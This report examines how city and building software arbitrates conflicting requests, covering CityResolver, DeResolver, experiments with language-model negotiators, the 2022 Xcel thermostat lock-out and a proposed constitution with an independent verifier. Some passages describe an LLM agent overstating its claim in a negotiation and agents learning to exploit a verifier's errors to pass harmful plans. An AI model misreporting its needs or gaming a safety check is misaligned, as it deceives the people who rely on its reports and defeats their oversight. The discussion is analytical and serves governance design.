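The paper's worked example is set in Manhattan. A traffic service requests that seven signals on First Avenue stay green for five minutes. An emergency service requests that three signals on East 4th Street stay green for three minutes to let an ambulance through. The streets cross at one signal, which cannot be green in both directions. The traffic service's request allows three minutes there instead of five, but that still conflicts with the emergency request. Two of the emergency service's signals, including the one at the crossing, are useful only together.

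Each avenue signal has a weight of 1 and each ambulance signal a weight of 2. The optimizer maximizes the sum of the weights of the accepted actions, subject to those conditions. Ma and colleagues list three options:

| Option | Avenue signals accepted | Ambulance signals accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 6 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 12 |
| 2 | 6 of 7 | 2 of 3 | 6 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 10 |
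| 3 | 7 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 7 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 9 |

Option 2 is strange because it refuses the ambulance a signal that nobody else needs. It is also not really the runner-up, since dropping any one of option 1's six avenue signals gives a score of 11. A strict top three would therefore be option 1 and two slightly worse copies of it, which would give an operator no real choice. A useful list needs options that differ, so whoever programs the selection has already done part of the arbitrating. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the optimizer can miss the option that does best on a particular requirement.

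The dashboard in the example covers four requirements:

- Noise near a school must stay below 50 decibels.
- Carbon monoxide at an intersection must stay below 40 milligrams.
- Ordinary traffic must not wait longer than a set limit.
- An emergency vehicle must not wait more than 10 seconds.

Option 3 meets the carbon monoxide, noise and traffic limits but breaks the ambulance limit most of the time. Option 1 meets the carbon monoxide and ambulance limits but breaks the noise and traffic limits. If the city requires the ambulance limit to be met, the program selects option 1.

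None of the four requirements covers pedestrians. While First Avenue has a green light for five minutes, anyone who wants to cross it must wait that long, and the operator would not see this on the screen. The paper's full list of 12 requirements includes a limit on the number of pedestrians waiting at an intersection, which the city could add.

### How bad is a broken requirement?

CityResolver can measure a violation in three ways. It can take the worst moment, the share of time over the limit, or the excess added up over time. The choice can change which option looks best. Here is a simplified version of an example in the paper, which compares two options over 25 minutes against a noise limit of 50 decibels:

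| Measure | 60 decibels for 12 minutes | 110 decibels for 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst excess | 10 decibels | 60 decibels |
| Share of time over the limit | 48% | 8% |
| Excess added up | 120 decibel-minutes | 120 decibel-minutes |

The steady noise is better by the first measure, the worst excess, and the short burst is better by the second, the share of time. The two are equal by the third. Ma and colleagues recommend the worst excess for strict limits, such as an ambulance's wait, and the share of time for things like pollution. A school might object to using the share of time for noise, because that measure prefers a short burst at 110 decibels, which would stop a lesson and frighten the children, to steady noise at 60 decibels, which is about as loud as conversation.

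In the simulated city, CityResolver did well on its own terms. These are the results for a conflict between the traffic and emergency services, averaged per intersection:

| | No arbiter | CityGuard | CityResolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements broken | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Emergency vehicle's wait | 21.0 s | 6.7 s | 9.8 s |
| Pedestrians' wait | 65.0 s | 60.0 s | 35.9 s |
| Vehicles waiting | 23 | 32 | 22 |
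| Noise | 67.7 dB | 72.4 dB | 46.5 dB |

In a harder conflict, five services broke 39 requirements with no arbiter, 32 with CityGuard, and 4 with CityResolver.

Pedestrians gained 24 seconds over CityGuard, but the ambulance lost about 3 seconds at each intersection, or half a minute over ten intersections. CityResolver reports no broken requirement because the ambulance's wait of 9.8 seconds is still under the 10-second limit. The limit does not distinguish between waits of 9.8 and 6.7 seconds, though the difference might matter to a patient in cardiac arrest.

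The noise figures are hard to believe. A drop from 67.7 to 46.5 decibels means that sound energy falls by more than 99 percent, although almost as many vehicles are waiting. Retiming the lights would not make real traffic that quiet, so the error probably lies in the simulator's noise model or in how the researchers averaged its output.

### Who sets the weights

The researchers chose the weights of 2 and 1 for illustration. In a working system, city policy would set them, and they could change with conditions. Ma and colleagues suggest, for example, that congestion matters more than noise and fumes at rush hour. Drivers might agree, but children walk to school during the morning rush, so the policy would relax the limits on fumes when more children are breathing them.

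A weight of 2 sounds like a promise that the ambulance matters twice as much as the traffic. What it delivers depends on how many signals each side asks for. In the Manhattan example, the ambulance wins easily because it costs the avenue only one signal. But a run of green lights is most useful when nothing interrupts it, so suppose the traffic service declared its seven signals all-or-nothing. The optimizer would then choose between two packages:

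- the ambulance's three signals, worth 3 × 2 = 6
- the avenue's seven signals and the one ambulance signal that doesn't conflict with them, worth 7 + 2 = 9

The ambulance would lose unless each of its signals had a weight above 3.5. If nobody checked how a service counted its requests, it could also raise its total by splitting one request into several smaller ones.

CityGuard's ranking avoids this weakness because no number of traffic requests can override an emergency. Some needs should probably be protected this way, with weights used only for the rest. CityResolver allows this through its automatic rules, one of which requires that the ambulance limit be met.

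Those rules would probably determine most of the decisions. In CityGuard's simulation, the congestion and pedestrian services clashed 20,313 times in an hour, or more than five times a second. Many of these clashes must have been repeats of the same conflict, because the pedestrian service issued a request about three times every four seconds at each location. Even so, no operator could review every dispute at 20 intersections on a dashboard. Humans would mostly be in charge of the rules, which they would have to write before knowing who was waiting at the light.

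In CityGuard, city personnel write the requirements in English and someone translates them into formulas by hand. This is normal for engineering standards, but the requirements also involve political choices. A council could debate in public how much noise to allow at a school so that traffic can move, but setting the limit in a configuration file makes that debate less likely.

### DeResolver: services that bargain

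A central arbiter needs information about what each service does and how much each request matters. A private company may not want to share this, and city departments may run separate systems. *DeResolver* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2022) therefore has the services negotiate with each other.

In their test case, three services share a traffic light. One tries to minimize vehicles' waiting time, one pedestrians' waiting time, and one pollution. They bargain over how long the next phase of the light should last:

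1. One service proposes a length, and the others accept or reject it.
2. If anyone rejects it, the next service makes a proposal.
3. The talks end when all of them accept the same length or time runs out.
4. If time runs out, the light uses a default setting chosen by the city.

In the paper's example, service A first proposes 50 seconds, which service C rejects. Proposals from B and C also fail. A then proposes 15 seconds, and the others accept.

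Each service uses a neural network, trained on earlier negotiations, to predict which lengths another service would accept. These predictions were right more than 90 percent of the time. A second model predicts which of those lengths the other service would prefer. It gives each length a score, and the probability that the service prefers length *a* to length *b* is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of *b* − score of *a*)). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent. If a service's offer fails, it lowers its demands by about the smallest amount that any of its opponents has recently conceded.

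Yuan and colleagues prove that if all the services use this method and their predictions are accurate, the agreement is *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no other setting would make one service better off without making another worse off. A Pareto-efficient agreement can still be unfair. If exactly one setting is best for cars, giving the cars that setting is Pareto-efficient no matter how long everyone else waits.

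The researchers simulated nine traffic lights in Shenzhen, China, with vehicle routes drawn from 246 real traffic cameras. They compared DeResolver with a fixed priority for vehicles:

| | Fixed priority | DeResolver | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles' wait, off-peak | 161.5 s | 172.4 s | +6.8% |
| Vehicles' wait, rush hour | 300.6 s | 412.6 s | +37.3% |
| Pedestrians' wait, off-peak | 22.9 s | 20.2 s | −12.1% |
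| Pedestrians' wait, rush hour | 33.8 s | 31.1 s | −7.8% |
| Weighted emissions, off-peak | 565 kg/h | 378 kg/h | −33.1% |
| Weighted emissions, rush hour | 3,085 kg/h | 1,890 kg/h | −38.7% |

The paper's abstract reports a 33.1 percent improvement for pedestrians and 12.1 percent for emissions, but it almost certainly swaps the two figures. In the conference version of *DeResolver* (2021), the same results table has the two column headings reversed, which would mean that pedestrians waited more than nine minutes off-peak and 51 minutes at rush hour. The later table and the discussion in both versions match the figures above.

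The abstract also gives only the off-peak increase in waiting time for vehicles. At rush hour, vehicles waited almost two minutes longer and pedestrians saved less than three seconds. The main gain was cleaner air rather than time saved for pedestrians. That may be worth the delay, especially since the emissions figure gives extra weight to streets near schools and hospitals.

Letting the services take turns getting their way helped pedestrians about as much as DeResolver did. It also lowered off-peak emissions slightly more, but vehicles waited 290 seconds. The main advantage of negotiating was therefore that it delayed vehicles less.

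Bargaining also makes the outcome depend on which service negotiates best instead of on who sets the weights. In the conference version, the researchers removed the traffic service's ability to predict its opponents. Vehicles' wait rose from 172 seconds to 427 and pedestrians' wait fell from 20 seconds to 11, although nobody had decided to give drivers lower priority. In another test, the pedestrian and pollution services conceded only half as often, which cut pedestrians' wait to 18 seconds. A department that could afford better software might similarly shorten waits for its own users.

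DeResolver assumes honest services and a sensible default outcome for failed negotiations, and a city would have to ensure both. Yuan and colleagues leave malicious services to later work and expect regulation and monitoring to catch them. If the default favored cars, a traffic service with access to it could reject every offer until the negotiation failed. DeResolver reduces this risk by hiding the default from the services, but a service could infer it after a few failed negotiations.

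Speed is the strongest argument for such a system, because a committee of departments could not reach agreement in the time between two phases of a traffic light. The services needed 17.6 rounds on average to agree, which took about 0.05 milliseconds on an ordinary computer.

### Language models as negotiators and mediators

DeResolver's services exchange only numbers. Agents built on large language models can also follow an instruction such as "be fair" and give reasons for an offer. Two experiments in 2026 tested such agents on conflicts over shared resources.

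Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, simulated a local power grid with diesel generators, batteries and solar panels. One program tried to keep costs down, which in the hour they studied meant running the generators at 0.6 megawatts and drawing power from the batteries. The other prepared for outages, which meant saving the diesel and charging the batteries. A separate copy of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, negotiated for each program.

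The researchers compared direct negotiation, a mediator that proposed compromises, and a fixed formula, running 20 trials of each. The formula averages the two requests, giving more weight to an agent that moves toward the previous average. An agent's weight is its original distance from that average divided by its current distance.

For the generators alone, the cost agent requests 0.6 megawatts and the other agent requests 0, so the first average is 0.3. If the cost agent lowers its request to 0.45, it halves its distance from that average and its weight becomes 2. The other agent stays at 0 and keeps a weight of 1. The new average is (2 × 0.45 + 1 × 0) ÷ 3, which is still 0.3. A simple average would have fallen to 0.225, which would penalize the cost agent for compromising.

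Poudel and colleagues scored the results from 0, the worst outcome for a program, to 1, its best:

| Method | Cost program | Outage program |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first requests | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods beat splitting the difference at the outset, because the cost agent gave more weight to the batteries than the diesel and could trade one for the other. Direct negotiation used the resources most efficiently, but its results varied widely between trials. The researchers conclude that more structure made outcomes steadier and fairer but less efficient. The averages only partly support this, since the mediator left the widest gap between the two sides on average. The fairness claim is about individual trials, where direct negotiation could heavily favor one side, and those swings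 can cancel out in an average.

The facts were the same in every trial, but the outcomes differed because language models do not always give the same answer. Consistency matters more to a resident than to a power company. A resident who loses a dispute over a street on Monday could reasonably complain if an identical dispute were decided the other way on Tuesday.

In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two agents divide a road between automated and human-driven vehicles. Each agent, running on Google's small Gemma 3 model, claimed a share of the road in every round. If the claims added up to no more than the whole road, both got what they claimed. After five rounds without agreement, each group got a share in proportion to its traffic. Every extra round cut the value of the result by 10 percent, so each side lost about a third of that value by holding out to the end.

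The researchers told some agents to get as much road as possible and others to seek a division fair to both kinds of vehicle. They ran 1,080 negotiations across different mixes of traffic. Half of these runs gave the agents background information about traffic flow and safety, with these results:

| Instructions | Reached agreement | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 31.9% | 3.8 |
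| Only the human-driven side fair | 54.8% | 2.8 |
| Only the automated side fair | 83.7% | 1.8 |
| Both fair | 99.3% | 1.1 |

A single sentence about fairness therefore greatly affected whether the agents agreed. But agreement rates do not show which agent gave way, and a fair agent may have conceded more when facing an aggressive one.

The background information partly explains why it mattered which side was fair. It said that human drivers need longer gaps between cars, and the agent for human drivers used this to justify a larger claim, even when told to be fair. Without the information, agreement in that setting rose from 54.8 to 70.4 percent. More agreement isn't necessarily better, because if human drivers do need more room, a fair division should give it to them, and an agent without this information will settle too easily.

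One such negotiation deadlocked because the two sides' claims always added up to 115 percent of the road. The automated side lowered its claim in steps from 85 percent to 65, while the human-driven side raised its claim by the same steps from 30 percent to 50. In the last round, the agent for human drivers could have had 35 percent by asking for it. It asked for 50 and ended up with 22, its share under the fallback rule. A stronger model might have avoided this mistake, and the researchers caution that they tested only one model, with three repeats per setting.

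The transcripts are also relevant to DeResolver's assumption of honesty. Even though both sides were told to be fair, the automated side privately aimed for 65 percent and publicly claimed 70. The experiment's rules allowed this, but an arbiter that relied on such agents to report their users' needs would get inflated figures unless its rules discouraged exaggeration.

### Needs that no service speaks for

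The fairness instruction in the road experiment asked for a division fair to automated and human-driven vehicles. Cyclists, bus passengers and people crossing the road had no agent, so an agent could follow the instruction and still leave them with nothing. When both sides were fair, 36 of their 134 agreements left at least a fifth of the road unclaimed. Zhou and colleagues count these agreements as inefficient, but a cyclist might see the unclaimed space as room for a bike lane.

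The power-grid experiment has a similar gap, since neither program represented the people who live beside the diesel generators and breathe the exhaust. In one trial the agents agreed to run no diesel at all, which would have benefited the neighbors, but only because the cost agent gave up diesel to get more from the batteries. With different fuel prices, the agents might have agreed to run the generators, and neither would have opposed this on the neighbors' behalf.

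A service for a group of residents may not represent all of their needs. DeResolver's pedestrian service minimizes waiting time, which it can do by making the lights change often, but an older person who walks slowly needs the light to stay green long enough to cross. The woman who needed 24 seconds to cross a 60-foot street would be partway across when the 15-second phase in DeResolver's illustration ended, even though the pedestrian service had accepted that phase. The software would still rate the agreement as Pareto-efficient, because a longer phase would make one of the three services worse off and no service's score includes her safety.

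The main results for Shenzhen have this problem too. The services could choose any phase length from 1 to 60 seconds, and the shortest phases don't give anyone time to cross. Yuan and colleagues also tested minimum green times. With a minimum of 30 seconds, enough for the slow walker, vehicles' off-peak wait rose from 172 to 193 seconds. Emissions rose by 13 percent, and pedestrians' average wait rose from 20 to 25 seconds. Five more seconds seems a small delay to let slower people cross safely, but it is a conflict between pedestrians, and it is hidden when a single service represents them all.

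A city could represent such needs by adding services. For example, an agent for slow walkers could reject any phase that was too short. But there are many needs, and because DeResolver requires unanimity, each new service adds a veto and makes deadlock more likely. With CityResolver's weights, groups could end up competing to have the most services. Somebody would also have to pay for an agent to represent people who are seldom organized or profitable to serve.

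Requirements are a better way to protect people whom no service represents. CityResolver checks every option against the city's requirements, even if no service requested them, so a noise limit protects schoolchildren who have no agent. DeResolver could do the same by setting a minimum crossing time that the services cannot negotiate down. However, a result just inside a limit counts as acceptable, as the ambulance's 9.8 seconds showed. Limits also protect only the people the city thought to consider.

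The US National Science Foundation (NSF), describing a project that helped fund DeResolver, warned that the harm from service conflicts is likely to be concentrated in particular neighborhoods or groups, such as people with respiratory illness. Averages like those in the Shenzhen study can't show this, because emissions could fall by a third on average across nine intersections and still rise at the one near an asthma patient's home. The project was meant to make the software fairer between groups by building socially acceptable trade-offs into how it resolves conflicts.

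### From simulation to the street

All of these systems performed well in simulated environments that the researchers had built. The Virginia group used SUMO, a popular traffic simulator, both to forecast each option's effects and to simulate the city where the option was carried out, so the forecasts were bound to look accurate. On a real street, a forecast can be wrong because a delivery van has blocked a lane or a school has let its pupils out early.

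People are the hardest part to simulate. The CityGuard paper states that the program assumes everyone complies with its orders and relies on new sensor readings to correct it when they don't. In the Shenzhen study, the vehicle routes were real but the pedestrians were invented, arriving at a steady rate of one every four or five seconds. Real pedestrians come off buses in groups, cross against the light when the wait is too long, and include people who need help. The study's gain for pedestrians was under three seconds, so errors of this kind could easily cancel it.

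The comparisons also favor the new systems. With "no arbiter", services competed for control of the same lights with nothing to resolve the conflict, which no city would allow. Hangzhou's platform already clears the way for ambulances, and outperforming a system like that would be more impressive. CityGuard is a fairer comparison, but the same group designed it and describes its method of resolving conflicts as simple.

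The simulations support some narrower conclusions. Optimizers and negotiating programs are fast enough for traffic lights. Considering requests in combination can avoid needless refusals that a strict ranking would make. Changing the weights, the default or a negotiator's skill can shift minutes of waiting from one group to another, which is a good reason to treat those settings as public decisions.

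A city that wanted better evidence could first run an arbiter alongside its control room without connecting it to the traffic lights. Staff could compare its predicted waits and noise levels with what the sensors recorded, and have observers count the people who did not finish crossing in time. If the predictions were accurate, the city could try the arbiter at a few intersections, with minimum crossing times fixed beforehand. NSF's description of the follow-on project included a real-world implementation with partners in Newark, New Jersey.

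## A proposed constitution for the agents that run buildings and streets

On August 30, 2022, Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest utility, locked the smart thermostats of about 22,000 customers while temperatures were in the 90s Fahrenheit. CPR News (2022) reported that Comanche 3, a 750-megawatt coal unit in Pueblo, had failed so suddenly that the company had no time to warn customers.

In Arvada, near Denver, Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home and found a message about an "energy emergency". The thermostat stayed at 78 or 79 degrees, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Some customers reported on social media that their homes had reached 88.

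The lock-out set an individual's need for a cool home against society's need for a reliable power supply. Electricity supply and demand must always match, and excess demand can damage equipment and cause long blackouts (O'Connor, *Electricity Demand Response*, 2026). A utility can prevent this by cutting off one area after another or by having many customers each use a little less.

### What customers had agreed to

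Xcel said the locked thermostats belonged to members of AC Rewards, a voluntary program that lets the company adjust thermostats when demand is high. Members received $100 for joining and $25 a year. Xcel had adjusted their thermostats 35 times in six years, and members could override the change each time.

Xcel had reserved the power to refuse a customer's override. 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* reports that the company's website let customers opt out at any time except in rare system emergencies. The terms Xcel filed in 2019 for the same program in Minnesota were more precise. They allowed the company to call a mandatory event only after the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid standards, issued an alert that a utility could no longer meet its customers' expected demand, and they required Xcel to notify customers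 by email.

The lock-out was therefore probably within Xcel's rules, but customers had good reason not to expect it. Every earlier adjustment had come with an override, and many people had barely noticed them. Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) includes an evaluation by the consultancy Guidehouse, which surveyed 220 customers just after adjustments in 2020. Only 44 percent knew that one had taken place, and 44 percent of those had opted out, or about 20 percent of everyone surveyed. Guidehouse also drafted sample marketing text telling customers that they could change the setting "at any time".

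Some people in the locked homes may not have agreed to the program. One member of a household can enroll, and everyone else has to live with the temperature. Participants surveyed in 2020 had about three people at home in summer, so the lock-out could have affected more than 60,000 people. Thomas Nunley told Denver7 that he had never joined or received a payment. When he called Xcel, no supervisor was available, and more than a week later nobody had called him back.

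### What changed afterwards

Xcel promised better communication but no new limit on its control. Emmett Romine, a vice president, told Denver7 that the company might use such programs more often and would look for ways to keep customers informed. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reports over 6,300 new participants in the first nine months of the year and does not mention the lock-out.

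The program is still running. On August 7, 2025, another hot day, Xcel Energy (2025) announced it was activating AC Rewards and warned that rotating power cuts of up to an hour might be needed. Google, whose Nest thermostats joined the program in summer 2022, tells owners that they will "always remain in control", but also says that Xcel may need to call a "critical" event at any time of day. It is unclear whether customers can now override an adjustment in an emergency.

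### Four conditions for a constitution

In July 2026 a researcher at Cardiff University's School of Engineering proposed a general way to govern such conflicts. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, argues that most safety work tries to make each agent safe by itself. But a building may contain agents from several vendors, acting for the owner, the tenants and the grid, and agents that are safe individually can do harm in combination. Ghoroghi therefore treats the building as a small society that needs a constitution, meaning a set of higher-order rules that machines can interpret and that meet four conditions:

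1. The rules bind every agent admitted to the building, whoever built it.
2. They govern how anyone makes, changes or repeals lesser rules, such as tariffs or the normal range of room temperatures.
3. They are *entrenched*, which means that changing them takes a more demanding procedure than changing a lesser rule.
4. Machinery separate from the agents enforces them while the agents are operating.

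The name of Ghoroghi's proposed constitution resembles Constitutional AI, a method introduced by the AI company Anthropic in 2022 that trains a language model to criticize and revise its own answers against written principles. That training shapes one model's inclinations, while Ghoroghi's constitution restricts what any agent can do to a building's equipment, whatever its inclinations. Ghoroghi writes that "no polity has ever relied on good character alone", but the two approaches could work together, since a well-trained agent would break fewer rules.

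### Blocking a violation or punishing it

The separate machinery in the fourth condition is a *digital twin*, a computer model of a building that sensor data keeps up to date. Engineers normally use one to monitor a building or try out changes. Ghoroghi would put it between the agents and the equipment as a *verifier*. It would check each command against the laws of physics, legal requirements, a carbon budget, and limits that protect people who had no part in the decision, and no command could reach a chiller or heater without passing.

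A rule can constrain an agent by making violations impossible, which is called *regimentation*, or by detecting and penalizing them, which is called *enforcement*. The speed governors that Cincinnati's petitioners wanted on cars in 1923 would have been regimentation, and a speeding ticket is enforcement. A governor works even on drivers who don't mind paying a ticket. *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities* (Billhardt, Fernández and colleagues, 2018) draws a related distinction for city agents built by different designers. Norms restrict in advance what the agents may agree to, and records of trust and reputation show afterwards whether they kept to their agreements.

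Ghoroghi would block a command if it would cause immediate harm to people who cannot renegotiate and the verifier can check for that harm in time. Other violations would go to an audit, with penalties for repeated offenses.

Many machines already have safety interlocks, and CityGuard rejects city services' requests that would break a requirement. Ghoroghi adds institutional safeguards to this kind of blocking. The verifier is independent of every agent it checks, reports how uncertain its predictions are, and gives reasons for its refusals, which can be appealed.

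### One summer afternoon in an office building

Ghoroghi uses the example of a single event in a mid-sized office building. One agent acts for the electricity grid, one for the building's operator and one for the tenants, and a fourth tracks carbon emissions. An ordinary rule keeps rooms between 21 and 26°C, but the tenants' agent may raise the upper limit to 27°C in exchange for compensation. The entrenched rules set an absolute ceiling of 28°C (82°F) in occupied rooms, safe operating limits for the chiller, a maximum power draw and a carbon allowance.

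1. At 13:20:00 the grid's agent offers payment if the building cuts its demand by 120 kilowatts between 14:00 and 16:00. The contract allows 60 seconds to commit.
2. By 13:20:15 the operator's agent has proposed running the chilled water three degrees warmer, and the tenants' agent has accepted a limit of 27°C. The plan would save 150 kilowatts, more than the grid requested, because the payment rises with the reduction.
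3. The verifier predicts that the top floor will reach 27.5°C at 15:40. Its declared margin of error is one degree, so it tests the plan at 28.5°C against the absolute ceiling.
4. At 13:20:19 it rejects the plan. It reports that the prediction breaks the 27°C limit and that, with the margin added, it also breaks the 28°C ceiling, which takes precedence.
5. The operator's agent submits a milder plan, with the water two degrees warmer and extra cooling from 13:30. This would save 120 kilowatts.
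6. The verifier now predicts 26.9°C, or 27.9°C with the margin. At 13:20:47 it accepts the plan and schedules the commands.
7. A permanent log stores both plans, the tenants' consent, the refusal, the version of the model and, later, the measured result. Every party can inspect it.

The carbon allowance plays no part in those 47 seconds. One afternoon's emissions are small and hard to forecast, so Ghoroghi leaves them to an audit based on meter readings. An agent that kept exceeding its allowance would lose reputation and could eventually lose access to the building.

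Ghoroghi writes that the block prevents the occupants' overheated hour, but the numbers support a weaker claim. The margin of one degree holds with 95 percent confidence. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution, the two plans compare as follows:

| | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Demand saved | 150 kW | 120 kW |
| Predicted peak | 27.5°C | 26.9°C |
| Chance of exceeding the agreed 27°C | 84% | 42% |
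| Chance of exceeding the 28°C ceiling | 16% | 1.6% |

The first plan would probably have stayed below the ceiling, but a one-in-six risk of exceeding it is high enough to make blocking the plan reasonable if the ceiling protects people whom heat could make seriously ill. The revised plan has about a four-in-ten chance of breaking the limit that the tenants' agent had just accepted, because the verifier adds its margin only when it tests the entrenched ceiling. The tenants might want the margin to apply to both limits.

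The outcome also depends on an optimistic margin of one degree. Ghoroghi calls that figure illustrative and notes that margins in real buildings are commonly larger. With any margin above 1.1 degrees, the verifier would have rejected the revised plan too. A less accurate model would therefore keep people just as safe, if its margin were stated accurately, but the verifier would reject more of the plans that help the grid.

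### Agreeing on rules before the conflict

Ghoroghi takes the idea of a two-level system from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in which James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock distinguished choosing rules from making choices within them. People who disagree about a particular decision may still agree on how to make such decisions if they don't know which side they will be on. For example, someone who doesn't know whether she will be healthy or ill in the next heat wave has reason to accept both emergency cuts in air conditioning and a limit on how hot a home may get.

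The argument is weaker when people already know their position. A landlord who lives elsewhere knows she won't be on the top floor. Ghoroghi relies mainly on a different kind of ignorance, since nobody can predict energy prices, the climate or regulation over the decades a building lasts. Owners and tenants share that uncertainty, but their interests still differ.

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities share fisheries, pastures and irrigation water without exhausting them. In the arrangements that lasted, the people affected by the rules could usually help change them, monitors were accountable to the users, and penalties started small. Ghoroghi cites work by Pitt and colleagues from 2012 that turned Ostrom's principles into formal rules for software agents. Electricity on a hot afternoon is like irrigation water in a dry month, in that capacity is limited and each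 user wants a little more. But the farmers in Ostrom's cases helped write their own rules, and programming agents to follow her principles doesn't give residents that role.

### What bargaining cannot achieve

If agents negotiated well enough, a building might seem to need few fixed rules. A theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 limits that hope. It concerns two parties who each have private information about what a deal is worth to them, where neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. No bargaining procedure can then guarantee all three of the following:

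- every worthwhile deal goes through
- neither party expects to lose by taking part
- nobody outside the deal has to contribute money

Ghoroghi applies this to insulating a rented home, where the landlord pays for the work and the tenant saves on heating. The landlord can gain by overstating the cost, and the tenant by understating the benefit. When the true gain is small, these misstatements can prevent a deal.

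Suppose the landlord's cost and the tenant's benefit are independent, and each is equally likely to be any amount from zero to €10,000. If both were honest and the work went ahead whenever the benefit exceeded the cost, the average gain per pair would be €1,667. The best procedure without a subsidy completes only deals in which the benefit exceeds the cost by at least €2,500, and its average gain is €1,406. To make every worthwhile deal go through, a government would have to contribute an average of €1,667 per pair, which would raise the average gain by only about €260.

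The landlord and tenant receive the subsidy, so the money is not lost, and these figures leave out the benefit of lower emissions. But the subsidy is expensive for what it achieves, which is why Ghoroghi asks how small it could be and still make honest participation worthwhile. Replacing the landlord and tenant with more capable AI negotiators would not remove the limit, because the theorem applies to every possible bargaining procedure. The theorem also does not cover people outside the deal, who need protection even when the bargaining succeeds.

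### Applying the proposal to the Colorado lock-out

Ghoroghi does not discuss Xcel's lock-out, but it is a useful test because it involved real homes and an actual emergency. Judged by the four conditions, Xcel's program fell well short of a constitution:

| Condition | Situation in Xcel's program |
|---|---|
| Binds every agent | Xcel's program and a thermostat maker's own energy-saving software could both adjust the same home |
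| Governs lesser rules | Xcel set the size and length of adjustments and published changes to the program in notices |
| Hard to change | The Minnesota terms were "subject to change any time" |
| Separate enforcement | Xcel decided to lock the thermostats and controlled the system that did it |

Some customers told Guidehouse that they couldn't tell whether Xcel or their thermostat's own software had changed the temperature. A shared log of every command would have shown which one had.

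With an independent verifier enforcing the office building's 82°F ceiling, Talarico's thermostat would still have been locked at 78 or 79. Residents of a home heating up to 88 would have regained control of their air conditioner, although that would not have helped if it was broken or too weak. The verifier would hardly need a digital twin for this, because a thermostat already measures room temperature and could unlock itself at a set limit. Xcel told regulators in April 2022 that it had implemented temperature thresholds, but it is unclear whether they applied in emergencies.

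Releasing the hottest homes from the lock would probably have made little difference to the grid. If each of the 22,000 adjusted thermostats saved one kilowatt, together they saved 22 megawatts, or about 3 percent of Comanche 3's capacity. If 20 percent of customers would otherwise have overridden the change, as in 2020, the lock preserved only 4.4 of those megawatts. More people might have overridden it on such a hot day, and a grid close to failure may need every megawatt. Still, exempting 1,000 households with a medical need would have reduced the savings by only about one megawatt.

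The office in the earlier example could decline the grid's offer and lose only a payment, but if too many Colorado homes had dropped out, Xcel might have had to start rotating blackouts. Suppose the constitution had two entrenched rules, one that no home may exceed 82°F and one that the grid must keep running. In a severe enough shortage, blocking a command in order to uphold the first rule would break the second, so somebody would have to rank them. Ghoroghi wants that ranking to be explicit and open to challenge, but doesn't settle how to justify it.

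One possible ranking would allow thermostat locks up to a temperature limit, exempt people with medical needs, and use short rotating blackouts if the locks were not enough. Blackouts would spread the burden among Xcel's 1.5 million Colorado customers rather than the 22,000 who had joined a program to help. But they would also stop elevators and home medical equipment, so they might do more harm even if the burden were shared more fairly.

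Giving residents reasons and a way to appeal would have been a clearer improvement. Nunley could have asked an independent body to check whether he had ever enrolled, and received compensation if he had not. Lisa Bledsoe of Greeley paid $99 for a technician who found nothing wrong with her air conditioner. She was not in AC Rewards but had joined an older Xcel program a decade earlier, and came to suspect that the company had been controlling it. A short notice of who had changed what, and until when, could have saved her the money.

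### Who checks the verifier

A verifier can wrongly allow a harmful command or block a harmless one. Sensors drift, and a model becomes outdated when tenants move walls or add equipment. Ghoroghi would have the verifier re-estimate its margin every week from its own past errors, publish that margin, and log every decision for outside auditors. People at an independent audit institution would hear appeals, and anyone harmed by a verifier's error would be compensated. In the office example, an appeal could hardly finish within the 60 seconds allowed, so it could lead to compensation for the operator or a correction to the model but could not save that afternoon's deal.

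Ghoroghi's main reply to the danger of error is that an imperfect check on a building's equipment is better than none, just as an imperfect court is better than no court. This is persuasive for the office, where a wrongful refusal costs some money, but less so for commands that could be dangerous to block, such as an order to start the fans that clear smoke from a stairwell. Every command also has to pass through the verifier, so a crash could leave a building without working controls unless its designers added a fallback.

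Wrongful refusals are also hard to detect, because when the verifier blocks a plan, nobody finds out how warm the top floor would have become. Its errors can be measured only on the plans it allowed, which tend to be milder, so auditors would know least about its accuracy near the limit.

The agents might also learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Ghoroghi cites Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being good once people use it for control. An operator's agent that earns more for each kilowatt saved has a reason to search for plans whose heat the model underestimates. The verifier's past errors would then be a poor guide to its future ones. Publishing its margins and records, which accountability requires, would make the search easier. Auditors could submit difficult plans of their own to a test copy of the verifier to find its weak points before the agents did.

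### Who writes the rules, and for whom

Ghoroghi describes the 28°C ceiling as a political choice. Changing it would require advance notice, the consent of every class of party, and human approval. These requirements would stop an owner from quietly raising the limit to 30°C, but would also let the owner veto lowering it to 26°C after someone had collapsed in the heat. Entrenchment protects the first version of a rule, good or bad, and a limit suited to past summers may not suit future ones. Ghoroghi accepts that some rules need to be easy to revise and treats the difficulty of revising each one as a design choice, but how difficult each should be remains an open question.

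Turning existing law into such rules would also be difficult. Room temperature is an easy case because a sensor can measure it and a regulation can state a number. But laws and leases also use words such as "reasonable", often so that a judge can consider circumstances nobody foresaw. Ghoroghi therefore expects lawyers to work on the translation with computer scientists.

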